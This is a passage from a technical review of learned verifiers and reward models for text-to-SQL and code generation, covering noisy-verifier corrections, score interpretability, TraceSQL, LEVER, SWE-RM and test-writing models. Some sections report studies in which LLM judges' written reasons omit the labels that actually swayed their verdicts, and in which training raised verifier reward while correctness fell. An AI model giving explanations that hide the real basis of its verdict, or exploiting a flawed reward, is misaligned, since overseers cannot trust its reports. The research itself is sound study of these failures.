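With an FRR of 0.2 and an FAR of 0.4, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −1. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 for a right answer and 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect verifier. The individual rewards become more extreme as *J* shrinks. For GradeSQL-7B they would be about 3.8 and −3.3, which would make each update very noisy. Cai and colleagues also propose a more stable correction that needs only the FRR.

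With either correction, the developer still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, the second correction failed when the labels repeated the model's own mistakes, even though it was given the true error rates. Some of BIRD's wrong labels match common generator mistakes and could cause the same problem.

Training needs an independent check when the verifier makes systematic errors. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's verifier reward rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend. In the trigger-word experiments, using a trusted verifier on every tenth step was enough to restart stalled training, but preventing a collapse required using one on every second step. For SQL, the trusted check could be execution match on questions whose references an expert has corrected, with the learned verifier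 supplying rewards for the rest.

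## Why a score does not show its reasons

The labels used to train an outcome reward model record whether a candidate's result matched the reference, but not what was wrong with it. Suppose two verifiers both give the plain count in the customer question a score of 0.1. The first bases its score on the fact that one customer can appear in several rows of `orders`, while the second has only learned that "how many customers" usually goes with `DISTINCT`. They have the same loss on this example, so training on it doesn't favour either one. But only the first would accept a plain count on a table with one row per customer, where that query is correct.

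Even a verifier that had found a specific mistake would have no way to report it. Before GradeSQL-7B answers, it turns the prompt into a list of several thousand numbers, **h**. The logits for "Yes" and "No" are weighted sums of these numbers. If **u** and **v** are the two lists of weights, the score is

1 / (1 + e^−(**u** − **v**)·**h**)

A score of 0.31 means that (**u** − **v**)·**h** = log(0.31/0.69) = −0.80. Countless different lists **h** give that total and therefore the same score.

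Tritto and colleagues suggest that their verifier's score reflects a query's structural consistency, its fit with the schema, and its robustness to spurious matches. They don't test this. The claim about spurious matches is especially doubtful, because execution match labels them "Yes". They call for more transparent verifiers in future work.

### Two queries with the same score

Suppose a verifier gives 0.31 to both of these answers to the customer question:

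- Query A: `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders`
- Query B: `SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM (SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE order_date LIKE '2025%' GROUP BY customer_id)`

Query A has no condition on the year, so it counts everyone who has ever ordered. Query B is correct. Its `GROUP BY` leaves one row per customer, and the outer query counts those rows. Most people would use `DISTINCT` instead, and a verifier trained on few queries like B might score it low for that reason.

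A user needs to know that Query A is missing the year condition to repair it, and that the verifier scored Query B low because of its unusual form, not an error, to use it. With only the score of 0.31, the system withholds both queries or tries again, and so discards Query B even though it is correct.

The reasons behind a score matter when someone has to repair a query, decide whether to override a rejection, or find out why a verifier keeps failing on one database. They matter less when a system is choosing among candidates, since it only has to rank them correctly.

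### Removing part of the input

Researchers can find out what a verifier depends on by removing part of its input and measuring how much worse it does. Richardson ran this kind of test on an untrained judge. Its AUROC was 0.692 with only the question and the query, 0.688 with the schema added, and 0.724 with both the schema and BIRD's hint. The judge was probably GPT-4o-mini, since the last figure matches that model's score elsewhere in the study.

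The hint helps because it often defines a term in the question, such as which blood values count as abnormal. Without that definition, even an expert would have to guess.

The schema's lack of effect is harder to interpret. The query already names the tables and columns it uses, so removing the schema may take away little that the judge needs. The schema could also help the judge on some queries and mislead it on as many others, which could change individual scores a lot but leave the AUROC the same.

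Richardson takes the result as evidence that the judge reasons about whether the query answers the question, instead of looking up schema content. But a judge that relied on surface patterns in the question and the SQL could produce the same three numbers. A run with the query alone would have helped, because a judge that scored nearly 0.69 without seeing the question could hardly have been comparing the two.

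This kind of test measures which information a verifier uses on average. It can't explain why Query A got 0.31.

### Editing a query and watching the score

A developer can test a single query by changing one thing and scoring it again. If adding the year condition to Query A raises its score from 0.31 to 0.85, the missing condition was probably the main reason for the low score. Suppose instead that replacing `GROUP BY` with `DISTINCT` in Query B raises its score from 0.31 to 0.80. That edit doesn't change the answer, so the score depended on the form of the query.

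The second kind of edit is especially useful because it exposes a fault in the verifier without requiring the right answer. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) applies it to language models that judge Python programs. Replacing the variable names with random 24-character strings made the judges more likely to rate a program as correct, even though the program behaved the same and was probably harder for people to read. Longer names had a stronger effect. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also uses edits that keep a program's behaviour, such as swapping two independent statements, to check whether correct verdicts depended on luck or on understanding the code.

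Testing each edit takes only one more pass through a verifier like GradeSQL-7B. But somebody has to think of the right edit, and a user who already suspects that the year condition is missing doesn't need the verifier to find it. An edit can also change several things at once. For example, adding a condition also makes the query longer, and the verifier may give longer queries higher scores.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

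Attribution methods divide a score among the inputs that produced it. The best known, SHAP, adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It starts from the model's average score, reveals the facts about one query one at a time, and records how much the score changes with each. Each change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages each fact's change over all possible orders.

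For example, suppose a verifier uses two facts about Query A: the question names a year, and the query has no date condition. The verifier's average score is 0.50. Given only the first fact, it would score Query A at 0.48. Given only the second, it would score it at 0.46. Given both, it scores it at 0.31.

| Order | Change from "question names a year" | Change from "no date condition" |
|---|---|---|
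| Year first | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Date condition first | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.085 | −0.105 |

The two SHAP values add up to −0.19, which is exactly the difference between 0.50 and 0.31. The method's main attraction is that it accounts for the whole score. Its weakness here is that it reports the two facts as separate contributions, when only their combination is a mistake. Many correct queries, for example, have no date condition.

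Attribution applied to the words of a prompt has a further problem with Query A, because a missing filter has no words to highlight. The method might highlight "2025" in the question, but a user would still have to work out what that meant.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal activity into many separate directions, some of which have a recognisable meaning. In a Gemma 2 model that writes code, one direction predicted errors fairly well, with an F1 of 0.821, but the corresponding direction for correct code reached only 0.504. Removing the directions associated with correct code damaged 83.62% of outputs, compared with 18.97% for a control, which is good evidence that the model uses them. But these directions come from a model that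 generates code, not a reward model, and a direction that predicts errors doesn't identify which error occurred.

### Asking for written reasons

A generative verifier writes a critique along with its verdict. Tian and Zhang's system, described in *PV-SQL* (2026), prompts a language model with a checklist covering filters, joins, ordering and output format. One item is whether the query should use `COUNT` or `COUNT(DISTINCT)`. The model returns a verdict and a list of issues, each with a severity, a description and a suggested fix. For Query A, it might report that the year condition is missing, which the user needs to know.

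Such a critique can fail by being wrong about the query, or by being right about the query but having little to do with how the model produced its score.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, measured the first kind of failure. They collected 1,019 correct and 999 incorrect queries for BIRD questions, after removing faulty references, and had two PhD students label each error with one or more of 31 types. This is also the study behind the estimate that 6.91% of BIRD dev references are wrong. GPT-4o recognised 85.29% of the incorrect queries as incorrect, but it was much worse at naming the errors:

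| Error in the query | Share of cases in which GPT-4o named it |
|---|---|
| Missing condition that the question states | 67% |
| Wrong column | 33% |
| Missing or unnecessary `DISTINCT` | 7% |
| Wrong type of join | 0% |

GPT-4o would therefore have a fair chance of identifying the fault in Query A but very little chance of identifying the one in the plain count.

GPT-4o must often have flagged incorrect queries for an incomplete or wrong reason. Going by the percentages, 360 of the 999 incorrect queries used a wrong column, and GPT-4o didn't name this error in 242 of them. It failed to flag only about 147 incorrect queries. Even if all of those used a wrong column, GPT-4o flagged at least 95 others without naming that error. Some of these may have contained another error that it did name.

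Accuracy also did not reliably indicate the quality of the reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same overall accuracy as GPT-4o, 76.81%, but identified only 36% of the missing conditions. The six models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

### Whether the reasons are the real ones

To test for the second kind of failure, researchers need a cause they control. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better of two texts and briefly justify the choice. They attached a made-up label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and repeated the test with the labels swapped. The texts stayed the same, so a judge that considered only their quality would make the same choice both times.

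When GPT-4o judged explanations of factual questions, swapping the dates shifted its choices by 30 percentage points towards the text labelled as newer. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points. Neither model's written reasons ever mentioned the date. An earlier study of the same kind, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that judges attributed such choices to clarity, fluency or completeness.

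Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B were exceptions on the factual questions. They mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, respectively, though it still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, they mentioned it 0% and 5% of the time. Whether a judge's reasons mention an influence therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

Failing to mention a cause doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint that influenced it. Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it had influence either, since a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. Real acknowledgements are also hard to detect. One automatic detector in that study agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real. Still, if swapping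 a label changes the verdict and the explanation mentions only clarity, a reader can't learn from the explanation what decided the verdict.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges choose between two summaries, first without labels and then with false ones. For the cases in which the verdict stayed the same, they measured how far the explanation moved towards the false label, and found substantial shifts. If the explanation changes while the verdict doesn't, the two can't have exactly the same causes.

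One proposed remedy is to have the judge write notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source, before it gives any scores. It can't edit these notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and final ranking on them. This made the judges much less sensitive to irrelevant labels. A SQL judge could similarly start by listing what the question requires and what each clause does. But even with locked notes, the model may already have been leaning towards a verdict when it wrote them.

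All these experiments used prose, and most used models much weaker than the best of late 2026. SQL queries are more clearly right or wrong than prose, so irrelevant labels may influence a SQL judge less. An easy way to test this would be to label one query as a senior analyst's work and another as machine-generated, then swap the labels.

### Training a verifier to give better reasons

One possible remedy for rewarding only the verdict is to reward the reasons as well. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) sample several judgements of the same pair of answers. When more than one reaches the correct verdict, they check whether each justification is valid and supports that verdict, and train the model to prefer the stronger one. They report that this improves both the verdicts and the reasons, and the method needs no human-written explanations. *R-Align* (2026) instead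 checks whether a critique contains the points that decided a human expert's judgement, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a strict match between individual reasons.

These methods can make a critique more accurate about the answer it discusses, but they only compare one text with another, so they can't check whether the model used the reasons in the critique. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that rewarding explanations can even favour plausible ones over faithful ones, since the reward depends only on the text. It cites experiments in which models rewarded for their whole written reasoning came to prefer unfaithful answers. For smaller verifiers, training on explanations may not even improve their judgments. Richardson's 1.5B model judged queries less accurately after training on a strong judge's explanations.

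A critique is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict. That matters little to a user who reads in it that Query A has no year condition, because the user can confirm this in a few seconds. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether the verifier will work on a new database, because the developer needs to know what its verdicts are actually based on.

### TraceSQL's 67 features

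Another approach is to choose the checks in advance and build the score from their results. *SQLens* (2025) combines named warning signals, some from the database and some from a language model, each meant to catch a particular kind of error. In *TraceSQL*, Shukla and colleagues train a small model on 67 named features of the question and the query. They argue that a low score from an ordinary reward model doesn't show whether the problem is a wrong column, a missing operation, or a misread question, and that developers need to trace a verdict back to its evidence.

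| Family | Features | Produced by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 10 | GPT-4o | Is the time period clear? |
| Question planning | 5 | GPT-4o | Does the query group the data as the question requires? |
| Pair analysis | 32 | GPT-5.2 | Does the database's documentation support this join? |
| SQL structure | 10 | A SQL parser | Does the query use `DISTINCT`? |
| Intent alignment | 10 | GPT-4o | Do the filters match the question? |

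For the ambiguity family, GPT-4o labels the question as ambiguous or not and outputs a probability and an explanation. A second step splits the explanation into claims and checks them against eight kinds of ambiguity, such as an unclear metric or an unresolved pronoun.

For question planning, GPT-4o breaks the question into an ordered list of requirements, and further calls check whether the query supports them. For intent alignment, GPT-4o describes what the SQL does, compares that with the requirements, and gives an overall score, a confidence, a decision to accept or intervene, and a reason for any intervention. Six more checks cover things such as filters, grouping and ranking.

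GPT-5.2 applies the 32 pair-analysis rules, and each verdict is used directly as a feature. A program computes the structural features without a language model, by parsing the query and recording whether it contains each of ten elements, including joins, `LIMIT` and subqueries. The system keeps all the explanations and supporting details, but the final model receives only the 67 features.

### The small model on top

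The training data comes from GradeSQL's balanced BIRD set. Shukla and colleagues found that 11,094 of its 30,686 examples were exact duplicates. Tritto and colleagues therefore can't have removed all repeated queries, and repeats don't fully explain why their labelled set was so much smaller than the set of candidates they generated. The balanced set also covers only 2,642 questions, about 28% of those in the training split.

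From these, Shukla and colleagues took 1,000 questions across 69 databases, with one correct and one incorrect candidate per question. An automated search tried 4,228 model configurations and chose a model made of seven decision trees with at most six leaves each. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to the features and gives a score, and the model averages the seven scores.

A tree with six leaves contains five questions, so the whole model contains at most 35. At least 27 of the 62 features that remained after preprocessing therefore can't affect any score. The model is small enough to print on a page, and a developer could follow every step from the features to the score by hand, which no one could do with GradeSQL-7B.

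### TraceSQL's results

On 1,521 generated queries from the 11 BIRD dev databases, TraceSQL had an F1 of 66.47% and an AUROC of 0.645. It did better than GradeSQL-7B on the same queries, though accepting every query would give a higher F1. Shukla and colleagues give no confidence interval, but with this many queries, the AUROC difference of about 0.06 is probably not due to chance.

According to the counts behind the published percentages, TraceSQL accepted 831 queries, of which 566 (68.1%) were correct. It rejected 690, of which 44% were also correct.

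| Database | Queries | Right overall | Right among accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Schools | 88 | 67% | 69% | 0.563 |
| Card Games | 190 | 45% | 57% | 0.647 |
| Codebase Community | 186 | 67% | 75% | 0.660 |
| Debit Card Specializing | 60 | 43% | 55% | 0.604 |
| European Football 2 | 126 | 64% | 75% | 0.694 |
| Financial | 106 | 51% | 64% | 0.635 |
| Formula 1 | 173 | 57% | 66% | 0.653 |
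| Student Club | 155 | 68% | 72% | 0.572 |
| Superhero | 129 | 76% | 82% | 0.627 |
| Thrombosis Prediction | 163 | 40% | 52% | 0.608 |
| Toxicology | 145 | 52% | 67% | 0.676 |
| All | 1,521 | 57% | 68% | 0.645 |

On every database, the queries TraceSQL accepted were right more often than the average query. The gain ranged from 2 points on California Schools to about 15 on Toxicology. TraceSQL's AUROC never fell below 0.5, while GradeSQL-7B's did on three databases. But TraceSQL accepted only 60.17% of BIRD's reference queries, ranging from 30% on the debit card database to 75% on the financial one, so its scores aren't comparable across databases either.

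The comparison with GradeSQL-7B leaves out the most obvious alternative, asking GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 directly whether the query is correct. In Richardson's study, GPT-4o alone averaged an AUROC of 0.710 over eight BIRD databases, while TraceSQL averages 0.631 over its 11 databases. The queries were different, so this doesn't prove that TraceSQL is worse than a direct judge, but it makes the missing test important. Shukla and colleagues call TraceSQL lightweight, which is true of its seven trees, but the whole system needs several calls to large models for each query. GradeSQL-7B needs one pass through a much smaller model.

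### What the leading features mean

Shukla and colleagues measured each feature's importance in several ways. One main measure, permutation importance, is the drop in AUROC after shuffling that feature's values among the queries. The other is the feature's mean absolute SHAP value.

| Feature | Fall in AUROC when shuffled | Average SHAP size |
|---|---|---|
| Uses `DISTINCT` | 0.0344 | 0.0074 |
| Uses `LIMIT` | 0.0335 | 0.0147 |
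| Uses aggregation | 0.0327 | 0.0073 |
| Additional grounding check | 0.0317 | 0.0199 |
| Documented meaning for text patterns | 0.0219 | 0.0117 |
| Documented rule for valid data | 0.0165 | 0.0070 |

If the SHAP values are in units of probability, as is usual for such models, even the strongest feature moves the score by only about two percentage points on average. Nine features are in the top ten on both measures, which suggests the list is fairly stable. But some features overlap. Queries with `LIMIT` nearly always have `ORDER BY` too (a correlation of 0.887), so the importance of `LIMIT` may be partly due to sorting.

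The top three features by permutation importance describe the kind of query rather than an error. For example, many correct queries use `DISTINCT`, and so do many incorrect ones. The model can't be using this feature simply to spot hard questions, because every training question supplied one correct and one incorrect candidate. It must have learned that when only one of the two uses `DISTINCT`, either using it or omitting it is correct more often. That pattern may reflect the habits of the generator or of BIRD's annotators, who often left `DISTINCT` out, and it doesn't explain why a particular query is wrong.

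The feature with the largest average SHAP value is the additional grounding check, which prompts GPT-5.2 to say whether any other issue materially affects the reliability of the question and query. This is close to asking an ordinary LLM judge whether anything is wrong. Of TraceSQL's 67 features, 57 are verdicts of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or details of those verdicts. A developer can trace the final score to a named feature, and that feature to a language model's written explanation, but that explanation may not be the real basis of the model's verdict. TraceSQL therefore moves most of the opaque judgement to the earlier stage where language models produce the features.

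No ambiguity feature is in the top ten. Both candidates for a training question have the same ambiguity features, so those features can't distinguish the right one from the wrong one. Shukla and colleagues point this out and warn against concluding that ambiguity is unimportant. Ambiguity could be quite useful for deciding whether to answer at all, but this training set gives the model almost no chance to learn that.

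The importance figures also come from the 2,000 training examples, not from new databases. The model's AUROC was similar on both (0.652 on the training examples and 0.645 on the new databases), which suggests that memorisation did not seriously distort the figures. The features could still rank differently on databases with other kinds of queries.

### Tracing a wrong verdict

The supplement describes a mistake in which a user asks for the three best drivers at the 2017 Chinese Grand Prix and the points each scored. The candidate query joins the right tables, selects the race, sorts by points and keeps three rows. It fails execution match, but TraceSQL scores it 0.572 and accepts it.

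The trace shows that GPT-5.2 had approved the tables, columns and joins, and that GPT-4o had passed the ranking and the business terms, given the query a perfect overall score, and recommended accepting it. A developer can see from this that the checks found nothing wrong and that the output of the seven trees only reflected those checks, whereas GradeSQL-7B would give the developer only a score.

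But the trace doesn't identify the error. The query might sort the points in the wrong direction, return the drivers' names in a different form from the reference, or be correct but mislabeled. Someone would have to read the SQL and compare the results to find out, as they would without the trace.

Traceable evidence is most useful when a developer has many failures to study. If the same rule had wrongly approved most of them, the developer could rewrite its prompt or replace it with a test on the database. Unlike a critique, the structural features are also certain to be correct whenever the parser works. Shukla and colleagues plan to train on the full 5,284 paired candidates. They also plan to add their features to a reward model like GradeSQL's, which would show whether the features contain information that such a model lacks.

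TraceSQL's developers haven't tested whether its traces help people repair queries or decide which ones to trust, and results elsewhere suggest that this can't be assumed. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a system, tested on harmful-text detection, that summarises a judge's behaviour as a short set of rules. In a user study, people found the explanations significantly more useful than the baseline's, but their understanding of the judge improved only marginally. A suitable test for TraceSQL would give analysts a mix of right and wrong queries, some with only a score and some with the full trace, and count how many errors they caught and how many correct queries they rejected.

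## Reward models for general-purpose code

A SQL query returns one result on a given database, which makes it fairly easy to label. A program can run on countless inputs and may be right on some and wrong on others. Suppose a Python function takes a list of orders and a year, and should return the number of customers who ordered that year. If it counts that year's orders instead, it still gives the right answer whenever no customer ordered more than once that year.

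Benchmarks check generated code with unit tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected one, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test. The tests replace the reference query and the database used to check SQL. If none of them includes a repeat customer, a function that counts orders instead of customers can pass.

The queries in the earlier sections only read data, but a generated program might delete files, so a system has to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Many programming tasks involve more than one function. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and it may change several files to fix one bug. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for such agents, has 500 tasks based on issues from real GitHub projects. To solve a task, an agent's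 change has to pass tests that fail on the original code.

### Early rankers

Inala et al. (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, trained CodeRanker to predict whether a program is correct without running it. They argued that a system in real use often has no tests and can't safely run unknown code. CodeRanker also learns to predict how a program will fail, for example with an `IndexError`, which Python raises when a program reads past the end of a list. It learns from programs that fail to run, which GradeSQL's training set leaves out. Using CodeRanker's predictions to choose among generated programs improved the accuracy of several generators of the time.

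CodeT, another method from 2022, runs the programs on tests that a language model writes. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. If three programs pass the same eight tests and five others pass the same four, the first group scores 24 and the second scores 20, so CodeT returns a program from the first group. Synthetic execution, described earlier, is a similar idea for SQL, with an invented database as the test input.

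### LEVER's scoring rule

Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, trained a verifier that reads the question, the program and the program's result. The type or size of a result can reveal a mistake, as when the answer to a "how many" question is negative. To choose an answer, LEVER combines the verifier's score with the probability that the generator gave the program:

- The generator writes several programs, and the system runs each one.
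- For each program *x* with result *r*, the verifier estimates *V*(*q*, *x*, *r*), the probability that *x* answers the question *q* correctly.
- The system multiplies this by *P*(*x* | *q*), the generator's probability for the program.
- It adds up the products for all the different programs that return the same result, and picks the result with the highest total.

As a formula, the total for a result *r* is

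Σ *P*(*x* | *q*) · *V*(*q*, *x*, *r*)

where the sum covers the sampled programs that return *r*. The rule works for SQL too, so the customer question can serve as an example:

| Query | Result | Generator's probability | Verifier's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Distinct count | 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| Distinct IDs in a subquery | 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |

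The plain count has the highest probability and the highest product of any single query. But the products of the two queries that return 3 add up to 0.215, so LEVER gives the right answer.

The rule can still choose a wrong answer when the generator gives it a much higher probability than the correct one. If the generator gave the plain count a probability of 0.90 and the distinct count 0.05, the verifier would have to score the distinct count more than 18 times as high as the plain count for the rule to choose it. A reward model that ignores the generator's probability avoids this problem but loses useful information when the generator is usually right.

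In *LEVER*, Ni and colleagues report gains of 4.6% to 10.9% over a version of OpenAI's Codex on four datasets, one of which is Spider, according to the paper's code repository. Tritto and colleagues later found no benefit from showing a SQL verifier the query's result, possibly because newer generators make fewer mistakes that are visible in the result. LEVER's last step is also harder to apply to general programs, because the system must first choose inputs on which to compare them.

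### Trading accuracy for speed

Running a long test suite on hundreds of programs takes time, so a reward model could be useful even when tests exist. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a system loses by using one. The researchers trained reward models with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems from CodeContests and on arithmetic problems solved in Python. They also tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short functions that weren't in the training data.

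Each training example is a pair of programs for the same problem, one right and one wrong. The loss is

−log σ(*V*(right) − *V*(wrong))

where *V* is the model's score and σ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so this loss teaches the model to rank programs for the same problem, although Orlanski and colleagues describe the score as the probability of passing all the tests.

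A 7B Qwen model wrote 128 programs per problem. The table shows how often, in percent, each method picked a correct program from 64 of them.

| Method | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP | Programs per second, CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program | 2.55 | 84.21 | 66.36 | 64,778 |
| 1.5B reward model | 6.34 | 81.37 | 69.70 | 23 |
| Ten tests, then most common | 17.12 | 92.46 | 86.06 | 121 |
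| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.06 | 90.05 | 86.57 | 66 |
| All tests | 20.69 | 95.97 | 90.04 | 3 |

Orlanski and colleagues report that their reward models are 32.86% more accurate than choosing the most common program. That figure appears to be an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from CodeContests, where both methods are usually wrong. On HumanEval, the reward model did worse than choosing the most common program.

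They mainly recommend removing programs that fail a few tests and then letting the reward model rank the rest. They report that this is 11.64 times as fast as running every test, with 8.26% lower accuracy. But most of the benefit comes from the tests. After ten tests on CodeContests, the reward model gained only 0.94 points over picking the most common program, and it cut the speed nearly in half. On HumanEval, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Checking 100,000 CodeContests programs costs about $0.69 with ten tests alone, $1.30 to $2.40 with ten tests and a reward model, and $28 with the full suite.

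Passing ten tests doesn't establish that a program is correct. With two smaller generators, random sets of ten tests had false positive rates of 60% and 51%. These rates must be the share of passing programs that are wrong, because ten tests remove at least 90% of all programs on CodeContests.

### Small mistakes that look right

Orlanski and colleagues also examined programs that the reward model ranked among its top 16 but that failed the first test. Three patterns were 22 to 46 times as common in these programs as in correct ones: loops of the form `while len(x)`, arithmetic on very large numbers, and removing items from a list while looping over it.

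The reward model also failed to penalise programs that use `/` where they need `//`. In Python, `7 / 2` is 3.5 and `7 // 2` is 3. The correct and incorrect programs differ by one character, as the two customer queries differ only by `DISTINCT`. A test with an odd input exposes the mistake.

They calculate that the reward model ranked programs with such bugs about 31 places too high on average, which probably overstates the problem. The programs that failed tests had an average rank of 65 out of 128, compared with 97 for programs with syntax errors. But where 90% to 97% of programs fail, even a perfect ranking would give the failing programs an average rank of only 66 to 71.

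The reward model should be more useful when even one test is slow to run, for example because the system has to start a container and install a project's dependencies first. Orlanski and colleagues tested only single-file programs, so they couldn't measure this.

### Scoring an agent's work

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for coding agents. The model reads the full record of an agent's attempt, including every command and file edit, and outputs YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES relative to NO, as in GradeSQL. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, which reduces the compute needed to run it.

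The training data comes from attempts by Qwen3-Coder and Claude models at tasks from several public collections, labeled using each task's tests. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks for which each verifier chose a successful attempt from 32, for two versions of Qwen3-Coder.

| Verifier | How it judges an attempt | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | | 51.6 | 67.0 |
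| Agentless | Runs generated tests | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Gym | Reads the record | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE, first part | Runs generated tests | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| DeepSWE, second part | Reads the record | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | Reads the record | 62.0 | 74.6 |

With the stronger agent, three of the four older verifiers did worse than simply taking one attempt. SWE-RM gained 7.6 points, or 38 tasks.

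Much of the lead held by Shum and colleagues' model may come from its longer context window. Most earlier verifiers of this kind had a limit of 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the attempts fit within it. With the same limit, the model's accuracy was 67.4%, close to the older verifiers' results for Max. It rose to 73.0% with 128,000 tokens and 74.4% with 256,000.

The amount of training data also mattered. With fewer than 5,000 examples, accuracy could fall as the number of attempts grew, which is the overoptimisation described earlier. Accuracy improved little after about 25,000 examples, though calibration continued to improve.

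Shum and colleagues also tested verifiers on attempts from a generator they weren't trained on. A verifier trained only on Claude's attempts had an AUROC of 0.728 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, and one trained on Qwen3-Coder-Max's own attempts had 0.727. Training on both sets raised the AUROC to 0.751. Because Claude and Qwen come from different companies, these results are better evidence than the OmniSQL results that a verifier can be reused with a new generator. They don't show that an old verifier would work with a much stronger agent.

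### Why good selection isn't enough for training

Two early versions of the reward model improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when Shum and colleagues used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with one, while training collapsed with the other. The version that trained the agent successfully had an AUROC 0.095 higher and about a third of the other's calibration error.

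They conclude that developers should check AUROC and calibration before using a reward model for training. Checking AUROC makes sense because training uses the scores of all the attempts, while selection depends only on whether the top-scored attempt is right.

The case for calibration is weaker, because the experiment compares only two versions and the better one had both advantages. The training method also compares an agent's attempts at the same task with each other, so scores that are all too high by the same amount would do no harm.

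Calibration matters when accepting or rejecting a single attempt, and it depended heavily on the ratio of successes to failures in the training set. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the calibration error was 0.121 with two successes for every failure and 0.541 with one success for every eight failures. AUROC hardly changed (0.755 and 0.738, respectively).

This is probably because a model learns the success rate in its training data. In the second training set, 11% of attempts succeed, but Max succeeds 67% of the time. A model that scored every attempt 0.11 would have an error of 0.56, almost the same as the measured error. A developer could probably correct most of this error by using a few labelled attempts to rescale the scores, as Richardson did for SQL judges.

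### Combining tests with a learned score

Learned scores and tests can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Tests often leave many attempts tied, and a learned score can rank those. The score can miss a bug that shows up as soon as the program runs, which tests can catch. R2E-Gym, a 2025 system by Jain and colleagues, therefore used both kinds of verifier for coding agents. DeepSWE later built on both, and the table above gives the results for its two parts separately.

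Shum and colleagues combine the two in a reward for training. If *s* is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the agent receives

- 1 + *s* if its change passes the tests
- *s* if it finishes but the change fails
- −0.5 + *s* if it doesn't finish

A passing attempt gets between 1 and 2, and a finished attempt that fails gets between 0 and 1, so the score can never rank a failed attempt above a successful one. It only separates attempts with the same test outcome. This is especially useful on hard tasks where every attempt fails, because the tests alone would give the agent nothing to learn from. The drawback is that the score can't correct for a faulty test.

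An agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. On four other benchmarks, the combined reward gained 1.5 to 2.5 points. The learned score alone gave about the same results as tests alone. A badly calibrated reward model with a lower AUROC did 8 to 16 points worse than either on those four benchmarks.

The learned score's result is encouraging for tasks without tests. But SWE-RM was trained using test results, so its training tasks still needed tests.

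### Models that write tests

If a task has no tests, a language model can write them. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to do this. The model writes several sets of tests for each task, and the system chooses the program that passes the most sets.

The model that writes the tests was trained by reinforcement learning on programs known to be correct. In the basic version, a set of tests gets a reward of −2 if it crashes and −1.5 if it specifies the wrong output. If the program passes, the reward is the share of the program's branches that the tests reach, where a branch is one of the paths after a decision such as an `if`. Later versions give more reward for reaching the last few branches, which ordinary inputs tend to miss.

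The next table compares test writers by how often a correct program fails their tests and by how well the tests select among programs from GPT-4o-mini. All figures are percentages. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are HumanEval and MBPP with more tests.

| Test writer | Bad tests, HumanEval+ | Accuracy, HumanEval+ | Bad tests, MBPP+ | Accuracy, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random program | | 82.57 | | 71.32 |
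| CodeRM, 8B | 67.2 | 86.49 | 55.3 | 75.18 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 34.7 | 86.58 | 42.8 | 75.04 |
| CVeDRL, 0.6B | 14.1 | 87.05 | 16.3 | 76.93 |

CVeDRL, the best test writer, still produces bad tests about one time in seven. Part of its lead over CodeRM comes from putting fewer checks in each test, since one wrong check is enough to fail a correct program. On HumanEval+, CVeDRL's tests contain about two and a half checks each and CodeRM's about seven. If the mistakes are independent, about 6% of CVeDRL's individual checks are wrong, compared with about 14% of CodeRM's.

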